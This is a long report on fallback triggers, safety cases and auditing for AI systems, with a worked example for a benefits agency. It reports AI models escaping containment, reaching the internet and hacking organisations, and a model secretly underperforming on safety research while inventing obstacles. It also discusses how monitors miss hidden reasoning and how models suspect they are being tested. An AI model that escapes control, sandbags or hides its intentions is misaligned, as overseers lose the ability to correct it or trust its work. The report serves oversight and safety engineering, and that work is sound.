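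| Escape from a restricted environment, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. By August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

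This rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt, but the monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The August rule allowed about an hour from detection to pause, but this pause took nearly three.

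The automatic shutdown at the Salem reactor failed too, but operators there stepped in within half a minute. At OpenAI, detection worked and a person knew about the problem, but this did not lead anyone to stop it.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment (training to behave as intended). In the terms used for Cruise and Waymo, the research programme was paused, while the escaped model was withdrawn. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The earlier return criterion had let work resume with a gap still open, much as Waymo's had on the freeways.

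For the second return, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among their findings. Such weaknesses are better found by a developer's own tests than by a model in training, but each discovery also makes it harder to be sure that none are left.

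According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that it did not need a similar pause as long as its safeguards held. It cited a 186-page risk report. This condition works as a trigger only if the company defines what would count as its safeguards failing. By late September, according to TechSpot, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

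### The 35-second halt

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitor or a member of staff decides to stop a job, and Control Room marks it as stopped.
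2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay, which OpenAI is trying to remove, occurs because stored copies of earlier permissions take up to 35 seconds to expire. If Control Room breaks, is switched off or is tampered with, every request is refused until it works again. This is fail-safe in the engineering sense, like a reactor trip. The design suits a research job because stopping the job wastes time and money but doesn't cut off anyone who depends on it. It would be a poor design for the benefits agency's model.

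The halt fixes the step that failed in September, but it accounts for only a small part of the time needed to detect a problem and stop the model. If detection takes 15 minutes and the halt follows automatically, the halt's 35 seconds are less than 4% of the total. If staff first spend 30 minutes deciding whether the alert is false, the total is more than 45 minutes. Stopping a model's output also does not recall data it has already sent or necessarily end a program it has already started.

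OpenAI's main protection is now to keep the training offline, which gives the monitors more time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This trigger doesn't require judging the model's intentions, because no job in that environment should be online.

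### How far a trigger can rely on the model

Some triggers work only if the model alerts people, by asking for help when it is stuck or by openly refusing a task. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* shows how this can fail. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when it was framed as safety research. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

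The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A refusal would also have been a far more useful trigger, because staff could have reviewed the task or reassigned it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Developers therefore can't assume that a new model will be as open as the last one.

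Comparing results on matched tasks finds this problem without relying on the model's self-reports, but it takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 490 independent graded items under each framing. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the number needed in practice would be higher. The method can therefore trigger a review of a model, but it can't catch an individual piece of bad work when the model produces it.

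Monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This gives more warning than the answer alone, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including Anthropic's, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this reasoning. But a monitor can't confirm that the reasoning is honest just by reading it.

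Tests before release have a related weakness, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that it behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model suspects a test nearly every time. A threshold based on such tests therefore needs support from monitoring after release.

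Auto mode sensibly hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't sway it. However, the classifier may block a reasonable action because it never saw the reason for it. Limits on permissions, spending and network access depend even less on the model's honesty. They suit actions whose harm would be large and immediate, but they can't detect quietly poor work, which breaks no rule. A model's own requests for help are still useful, as long as preventing serious harm doesn't depend on them.

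### Thresholds, tests and outside checks

Some of the developers' limits are as exact as those in older industries. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether an agent stopped after three blocks or whether a job ended within 35 seconds. The thresholds for whole models are much vaguer. A bank's risk model enters the amber zone at its fifth exception, whether or not the bank agrees, while OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model is Critical. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News quotes the company in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision may well have been right, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify what the bar is.

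Developers need to test the whole backup sequence, from the first alert to the last output. The September failure occurred between two parts that could each have passed a test alone. As with rare errors, showing that a halt fails less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 realistic drills without a failure, or one a day for ten months. That is feasible for a system that stops research jobs, but harder for a model with many customers, because a realistic drill would interrupt their work. A developer could instead reroute a small share of traffic to the backup model and measure how well it performs.

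The largest difference between AI and other industries is in outside checks. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut, and California's DMV can take cars off freeways. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, but the institute offers expertise and does not seek to impose requirements. OpenAI wants training runs to depend on structured safety documentation, which it would write itself. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

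Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Someone seeking help with a weapon could adapt to a classifier's limits if they were public, whereas a reactor does not adapt to its published trip limits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These reasons justify hiding what a classifier looks for and where its cut-off lies, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding how often it flags harmless requests, how long a halt takes or how many drills have failed. Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, and OpenAI reported the delay in the September failure to the nearest half-hour, so at least some of this information can be public.

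Competition is another reason for vague thresholds, because a company that commits to an exact one may have to stop while its rivals continue. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell short, partly for this reason. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which all developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of several agreed capability levels. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has suggested using how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, to judge when it reaches a level, but has not specified the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

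## Safety cases for fallbacks

OpenAI's plan to require safety documents before training runs borrows from the **safety case**, a method that British industries have used for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A fallback needs such an argument because its parts can pass their individual tests and still fail together, as OpenAI's alert and shutdown did in September.

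A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. For a lift, one claim might be that it stops safely in a power cut. The evidence might be 200 tests in which engineers cut the power. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim, for example that they included full lifts as well as empty ones. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the results apply to a full lift.

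Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw these arguments as diagrams. It uses a different shape for each element:

- A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim.
- A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a goal divides into smaller goals.
- A circle holds a solution, which is a piece of evidence.
- A rounded box holds context, such as the operating domain, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications.
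- A diamond under a goal marks it as still unsupported.

Arrows run from the top goal down to the evidence, so a reader can follow them from any claim to its support. The diagram makes missing support easy to see, but strong and weak evidence appear in identical circles.

### Piper Alpha and the limits of checklists

Safety cases grew out of British nuclear licensing, which began after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. They spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. The platform's fire pumps could start automatically, but staff had switched them to manual so that the intakes would not suck in divers. After the explosion, nobody could reach the controls to start them. Following a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, regulations in 1992 barred companies from operating an installation until the regulator had accepted its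 safety case.

A checklist might have included the question "Does the platform have automatic fire pumps?", and the truthful answer would have been yes. A safety case has to explain how the crew would fight a fire at any time, including when divers are in the water. OMB's multiple-choice question about fail-safes is this kind of checklist item. Checklists are still useful because they are quick to complete, easy to compare and help people catch things they might forget. A safety case takes more work and needs a reader who can judge the argument.

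### Versions for learning systems

The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It also lists many hazards and topics that the case must address, which gives developers some of the benefits of a checklist. But it sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles.

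Researchers at York have published two methods for building the argument. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component in six stages: its role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its testing and its deployment. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system and includes a stage on what happens when it leaves its operating domain. The benefits agency would use AMLAS to ask whether its training data contain enough self-employed claimants, and SACE to ask what it does when legislators change the rules. Both methods provide GSN templates, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

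The UN rules for automated driving require a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and is free from unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley notes that authorities may audit the case or demand more tests. The word "unreasonable" leaves authorities a lot of room for judgement, but a written argument gives them specific claims to dispute.

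### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published early guidelines on 28 September 2026, during the pause that followed its model's escape. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes safety cases for training runs, which must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the case, such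 as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run.

The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert promptly but the run continued. A safer rule would pause the run automatically, as OpenAI now does for internet access, unless someone has shown in time that the alert is false.

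By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Outsiders can judge the procedure from the guidelines, but not the argument for a particular model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

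### A safety case for the benefits model

A short case for the benefits agency could read as follows.

**Top claim:** In any 20 working days, the agency makes no more than 1,500 wrong decisions, even when the model deteriorates.

**Context:** The total includes mistakes by the model, the backup rules and the caseworkers. If a claimant waits more than ten working days without a decision or an interim payment, that also counts as a wrong decision. (Otherwise the agency could meet the limit by deciding nothing.)

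**Strategy:** Follow a deterioration from beginning to end and show that each stage is under control.

| Sub-claim | What it states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The audit detects a doubled error rate within ten working days | Replays of past claims with known errors added; audits by staff who cannot see the model's answer |
| Readiness | The agency can switch to the backup within two more working days | Monthly drills; an approved budget for interim payments |
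| Acceptable fallback | The backup leads to no more than 48 wrong decisions a day | Tests of the rules on recent claims; caseworkers' measured error rate |
| Controlled return | The model resumes work only if its error rate is below 3% | At most 46 errors in 2,000 checked claims |

The argument from the sub-claims to the top claim is arithmetic. Normally the model makes 36 mistakes a day. If caseworkers get 6% of their 200 hard claims wrong, they make another 12, for a total of 48. When the model's error rate doubles, the total rises to 84. The worst 20 days would contain eight normal days followed by 12 bad ones, ten for detection and two for the switch:

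8 × 48 + 12 × 84 = 1,392.

That leaves a margin of 108 mistakes, which is enough to cover ordinary chance variation. Detection takes about three days on average, but the case must also allow for slower detection. A rise to just 3% might take more than 12 days to detect, but it would add only 18 mistakes a day, so the total would be 1,320 even if nobody noticed for all 20 days. The same calculation covers a repaired model that barely qualified to return to service.

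The backup uses fixed rules for 1,200 clear claims a day and caseworkers for 250 of the others. If the rules are wrong 1% of the time and the caseworkers 6%, together they make 27 mistakes a day, below the limit of 48.

Suppose a manager sees the queue growing and tells the caseworkers to decide 600 claims a day instead of 250. If the rush doubles their error rate to 12%, they make 72 mistakes a day. With 12 more from the rules, the total is 84, the same as before the agency switched off the failing model. The sub-claim that the fallback is acceptable now fails, even if the trigger worked perfectly and the switch was quick, because its evidence came from caseworkers who had half an hour per claim. If the manager also borrows the auditors to help with the queue, the sub-claims about detection and controlled return lose their evidence as well.

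The caseworkers could keep to their normal pace instead, but then the queue would grow by 550 claims a day. After four weeks, 11,000 people would be waiting, and interim payments of $100 a week each would cost $1.1 million a week. Once the money ran out, late claims would count as wrong decisions. The safety case therefore has to include how long the agency can afford to stay on the backup.

### The Nimrod review

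On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was destroyed. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, recalled in a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote the case. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few people there knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or badly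 controlled, including the one that caused the loss.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise because people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Haddon-Cave calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and warns that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can make the problem worse, since a GSN diagram begins with the conclusion its writers want to reach. Some of the diagrams he saw were yards long, and their complexity gave false comfort. Nancy Leveson made a similar criticism in 2011, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

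The benefits agency's case deserves the same suspicion. Its worst total, 1,392, is just under its limit of 1,500, and the agency could easily have calculated the total before choosing the limit. It should set the limit according to how much harm claimants can reasonably bear, before anyone calculates what the system can achieve.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. It recommended short "Risk Cases", written with help from the people who run and maintain the equipment. The new name was meant to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. Haddon-Cave noted in *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

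### Independent review

An obvious remedy is to have someone else check the case. Writing and reviewing need different people, so this doesn't conflict with Haddon-Cave's objection to outsourcing. Caseworkers should help write the agency's case because they know that claimants often send payslips late, but an outsider is better placed to question what everyone at the agency takes for granted.

A reviewer's independence is not enough to ensure a thorough review. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, London, heard that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. A reviewer of the benefits agency's safety case should therefore decide some benefit claims again and watch a drill, as well as read the reports on them.

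OpenAI's dissent report sensibly gives one person the job of disagreeing, but that person works for the company whose run may be delayed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessment is a stronger check than the dissent report, though an assessor invited by the company has less power than a regulator that can keep a platform shut.

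### Looking for defeaters

A **defeater** is a reason to doubt part of the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2015 that authors should build confidence by listing defeaters and eliminating them. Some defeaters attack a claim, others attack the evidence, and others attack the step between the two. A critic of the agency's case might raise one of each:

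- **The claim is false (rebutting).** The arithmetic covers a doubling of the error rate, but a faulty update could raise it to 10%. That would add 144 mistakes a day and break the limit in less than four days.
- **The evidence is wrong (undermining).** The auditors can see the model's answer, so they agree with it too often and count too few errors.
- **The evidence is right but does not support the claim (undercutting).** Every drill succeeded, but the agency held them all on quiet days.

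The agency can answer the first objection by cutting the switch time to one day. The audit should detect such a large jump within two days, which keeps the total under 1,500. The agency can also hide the model's answers from the auditors and hold some drills during busy weeks. If it can't resolve a defeater, it should keep the defeater visible to reviewers in the safety case or narrow the claim.

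The 2023 UK air traffic failure shows why reviewers need to check separately whether the evidence supports the claim. NATS could truthfully have cited its backup's separate hardware as evidence that the backup would work when the main system failed. A reviewer could have objected that both systems ran the same software, an undercutting defeater, without foreseeing the flight plan that caused the failure.

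This method depends on people thinking of the right objections. The agency is more likely to find them if it asks people with different knowledge, such as claimants' advisers and staff who handle appeals, and credits those who find serious flaws.

### Indicators that reopen the case

A safety case can stop being valid as the system and its use change. The Nimrod aircraft, for example, grew old, and the military flew it more often than before. UL 4600 addresses this with **safety performance indicators**, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. If an indicator passes its limit, the claim may no longer be true, and the developer must review the case.

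One indicator for the benefits agency's claim that its fallback is acceptable could be the median time caseworkers spend on a review. If it fell below 25 minutes for a week, the agency would have to measure the caseworkers' error rate again, even if nobody had made a wrong decision. A trigger changes how the system operates, while an indicator reopens the argument for letting it operate that way. Some measurements can serve as both. For example, a month without a drill should reopen the claim of readiness, and the agency might also tighten the model's limits until it has held one.

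OpenAI's plan connects safety cases and fallbacks more directly, since it calls for pausing runs when a new flaw may invalidate their safety case. At the benefits agency, though, an automatic switch to the backup would make little sense if the flaw were in the argument for the backup.

### Whether confidence can have a number

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the agency's four sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If the same cause, such as a staff shortage, would defeat all four, that confidence could be as high as 95%. If only one could fail at a time, it would be 80%. The reviewer can't choose between these figures without knowing how the doubts are related.

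All of these methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument also assume that the argument is complete. The Nimrod's safety case did not address the missing fire suppression, so no calculation from its contents would have included that danger. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods and reported in 2017 that they could give implausible results and needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Counting defeaters does not solve the problem either. A case that has resolved nine out of ten is not 90% certain, and adding and resolving some easy ones would raise the score.

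Small doubts matter most when a claim is very strict. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, where the system would then fail every time, the reviewer should expect a failure rate of just over one in 100, about 1,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that rate comes from the 1% of doubt.

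A single number for the whole argument is therefore not worth much. It is more useful for the reviewer to give a verdict on each sub-claim and name the most serious remaining defeater. Numbers are still valuable for evidence that comes from counting. For example, twelve monthly drills without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a switch that fails up to 22% of the time. A year of weekly drills without a failure would lower that upper bound to about 6%.

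## Specifying and auditing a trigger

The benefits agency's safety case depends heavily on one trigger, which replaces the model when its error rate doubles. An outsider can test this trigger only if the agency has written down exactly what should happen and when. A full specification could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Signal | The CUSUM score, a running total that rises with each wrong decision auditors find |
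| Data source | 100 claims a day that software draws at random from those the model decided alone, or 400 once the score passes 2.5. Auditors decide each claim without seeing the model's answer, and results count in the order of the draw. |
| Threshold | 5.25 |
| Reason for the threshold | It is the lowest score that keeps false alarms to about one a year |
| Accepted false alarms | About one a year |
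| Accepted detection delay | Three working days on average if the error rate doubles; the safety case allows ten |
| Action | Restore the previous version if the agency updated the model in the past 30 days. Otherwise, fixed rules grant clear claims, caseworkers take the most urgent of the rest, and people still waiting get interim payments. |
| Time limit | The model makes its last decision within one working day of the score passing 5.25 |
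| Responsible person | The head of claims or a named deputy, without further approval. If neither acts in time, the software makes the switch. |
| Missing signal | On a day with fewer than 80 finished checks, the score can rise but not fall. After two such days in a row, caseworkers also take the model's 50 least certain claims each day. After five, the agency switches as if the score had passed 5.25. |
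| Return criterion | At most 46 errors in 2,000 checked claims |
| Changes to the threshold | Only the chief risk officer, who does not manage the claims queue, after replaying the past year's audits |

The rule for a missing signal is the easiest to forget. If missing checks had no effect, the agency could keep the trigger from firing by not auditing. Counting each missing check as an error, much as the banking rules count a day without data as an exception, would be too harsh here, because eight errors are enough to take the score from zero past 5.25 and one auditor on sick leave means about 16 missing checks. The score cannot fall on a day with missing checks, because auditors in a hurry may leave the hardest files until last, and those are the most likely to contain mistakes.

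By contrast, a clause such as "escalate when confidence is low" has no number, deadline or responsible person, and it doesn't specify how to measure confidence. Language models that chose when to escalate had widely different thresholds, all of which would satisfy the clause. A testable version for single claims could read: "Before any decision goes out, the software compares the model's calibrated probability of being right with 0.89. If the probability is lower or missing, the claim joins the caseworkers' queue within one minute." An auditor who finds that a decision with a probability of 0.85 went straight to the claimant has found a violation.

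### Replays, faults and drills

An auditor can start by recalculating the score from the log, which is simple. Suppose the score stood at 3.1 on Monday evening, and on Tuesday the agency's audit team found 15 errors in 400 claims. The errors add 10.4 and the 385 correct decisions subtract 7.9, so the score reaches 5.6 and the model should make its last decision by Wednesday evening. The auditor can then check whether the model stopped by that deadline. The auditor can also compare the audited claims with all the claims the model decided. If self-employed people make up 8% of the model's decisions but only 3% of the audited ones, the sample probably isn't random.

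In a **replay**, the auditor runs the trigger on past data. The right answers are already known, so a computer can do this in minutes. The auditor might take a year of results, raise the error rate to 4% from a randomly chosen day, and repeat this 1,000 times with different start days. If 50 of the runs take longer than ten days to set off the trigger, the safety case's claim about detection holds about 95% of the time. The auditor should use data from after the agency chose the threshold, since a threshold tends to look good on the data used to choose it. A replay of the single-claim trigger also needs the model's proposed answer for every claim it escalated, which the agency has to record at the time.

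**Fault injection** means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Jarmak recommends stating the claim under test before causing the fault, then aiming the fault at the moment that the design is supposed to protect. The auditor would do this on a copy of the system, with expected results like these:

| Fault or change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Audit results stop arriving | Tighter limits after two days, and a switch after five |
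| 40% of claims arrive without an income figure | An immediate switch, without waiting for the score |
| The error rate on test claims rises to 4% | A switch, after about three days on average |
| Claims arrive from new postcodes, with no more errors than before | No switch |
| The switching program crashes halfway | It restarts and finishes without paying anyone twice |

The postcode test matters because a trigger that reacts to everything would pass all the other tests. For the last test, Jarmak proposes stopping the program at five points, from before the work starts to after it is safely complete. The dangerous point is after the bank has accepted a payment but before the program has recorded it.

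None of these tests involves the people who have to act, so the auditor also needs to run an unannounced drill. The drill starts with a false score of 5.3 and then uses the real staff, software and phone numbers. A Friday when the head of claims is on leave might be the best time, because the drill then also tests the deputy. At least one senior manager should know about the drill and be able to stop it.

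A live drill delays some claims. In one hour, the agency receives about 250 claims. The fixed rules would settle 150 and the caseworkers about 31, so roughly 70 would join the queue. The caseworkers can handle 50 extra claims a day, so they would clear these in a day and a half. This delay seems acceptable if the drill reveals a problem such as nobody having the password to the payment system.

### How many claims to check

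The auditor also has to check claims that nobody escalated, since the model may have made its worst mistakes with high confidence. Suppose an error, such as ignoring childcare costs, affects 1% of the model's decisions. By the earlier calculation for rare errors, the auditor needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. This assumes the auditor recognises the error every time. An auditor who recognises it 80% of the time would need 373 checks.

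Small groups take much longer. If carers make up 2% of claims, a random sample of 100 a day includes about two of theirs, so collecting 299 takes 150 days. The agency therefore needs a **stratified sample**, in which it draws a set number of claims from each group. With 20 extra checks a day on carers' claims, it reaches 299 in 15 days. It could also check all 36 carers' claims that the model decides each day, which would take nine days.

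The extra checks must not count towards the main CUSUM score, which assumes a random sample. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of carers' claims and 2% of all others. Its overall error rate is then about 2.2%, but in a sample of 100 random claims plus 20 from carers it would appear to be 3.5%. The score rises on average whenever the rate is above 2.9%, so the agency would eventually replace the whole model because of a problem with carers' claims, which are about 2% of the total.

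To save time, the auditor could have a second AI model screen the day's 1,800 decisions first. Suppose it flags 100 as suspicious, and people check only those and find 20 errors. The estimated error rate would be 1.1%. If the audited model made 36 errors, the other 16 are among the unflagged decisions, and the true rate is 2%. Statisticians call this verification bias. The auditor can correct it by also checking a random one in 20 of the unflagged decisions and counting each error found there as 20. The corrected estimate is right on average but very uncertain, because each error found in this sample raises the day's estimate by more than a percentage point.

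*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method. For each case, the method chooses an AI check, a human check, or an AI check that a person then verifies. It stops when there is enough evidence to decide between two possible error rates, such as 2% and 4%. In numerical tests that varied the cost of human review, it cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of AI-only and human-only checking, but it saved little when human review was very cheap or very expensive. If the AI checker's error rate is unknown, the method first needs a pilot sample judged by both the AI and people. The agency would have to repeat the pilot when its claims change, and the second model may share many of the first one's mistakes.

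Human auditors also miss errors, which can keep the trigger from firing. If the agency's audit team overlooks a third of wrong decisions, it will measure a true error rate of 4% as about 2.7%. That is below 2.9%, so the score tends to fall even though the model's error rate has doubled. An outside auditor should therefore plant known errors in the audit team's files and count how many the team finds.

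### What to report

The agency should publish five measures, with definitions that make it hard to flatter the results.

| Measure | Definition | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | The score passed the threshold but the action did not follow in time, or the model deteriorated and the score never passed it | The two kinds separately, because the first is a failure to act and the second a failure to detect |
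| False triggers | The agency switched, and the model then passed the return test without any repair | The wrong decisions and delays that the switch caused |
| Time to fallback | From the score passing the threshold to the model's last decision | The slowest case as well as the median |
| Overrides | Someone cancelled, delayed or reversed the action | Who did it, why, and what the model's error rate turned out to be |
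| Threshold changes | Any change to the threshold, the sample or the definition of an error | What would have happened in the past year under the new rule |

Overrides show whether the trigger still moves the system into its fallback mode. If managers cancel four out of five switches to the fallback mode, the trigger is in practice only an alarm.

A trigger that averages one false alarm a year has a 37% chance of producing none in a given year, but only a 5% chance of producing none in three years. If it hasn't fired in three years, the auditor should suspect that the audit team is missing errors or that someone has disconnected the score. The model may also have become better than its assumed error rate of 2%, which a fresh sample would show.

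### Logging rules and standards

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs from December 2027 at the earliest. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it does not specifically require a record of the threshold in force or the time of a switch.

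Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Security Boulevard's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum under Article 26, which covers deployers such as the benefits agency. Six months is too short for auditing a rare trigger, because if the agency's model is healthy, there is a 61% chance that the logs from that period contain no switch. The agency could keep the scores, thresholds and times for several years without keeping claimants' personal data for as long.

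*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that software logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough, because many serious failures arise in how people and AI divide the work, oversee it and repair mistakes. For example, if a log shows when a caseworker approved a refusal but not when they opened the file, an auditor can't tell whether the review took half an hour or ten seconds.

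Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one recognised by the European Commission, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The first for the AI Act is EN 18286, on providers' quality management systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced its publication in July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers matters such as documentation and control over a system's life cycle, but a provider could follow it carefully and still choose a poor threshold.

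The logging standards are closer to the subject but further from completion. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was released for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has sections on which events to log, protecting the logs, and continually reassessing the list of events. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common requirements and an information model for logs. The international standard had reached its final draft by June, when Adam Leon Smith noted in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither standard was finished.

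Two more European drafts are relevant to triggers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a September draft on human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001, a general management standard for organisations that make or use AI, was adopted as a European standard this year, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026).

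The rules for automated vehicles are more concrete. UN News reports that the UN rules adopted in June require vehicles to carry a system that stores safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. Guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes time-stamped records of when automated driving starts and stops and when a vehicle leaves its operating domain. According to Sidley, the companion global regulation protects the data against manipulation, which matters because an operator's log is weak evidence if the operator can edit it. June amendments in the GlobalAutoRegs register also require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Those images may be enough to explain a collision, but they would not show how a car came to block an ambulance for many minutes, because investigators would need the times when each stop began and ended.

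CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data could raise costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a fair concern about video, which takes a lot of space, but a weak argument against recording the time of each fallback, which takes a few bytes.

### Outside audits

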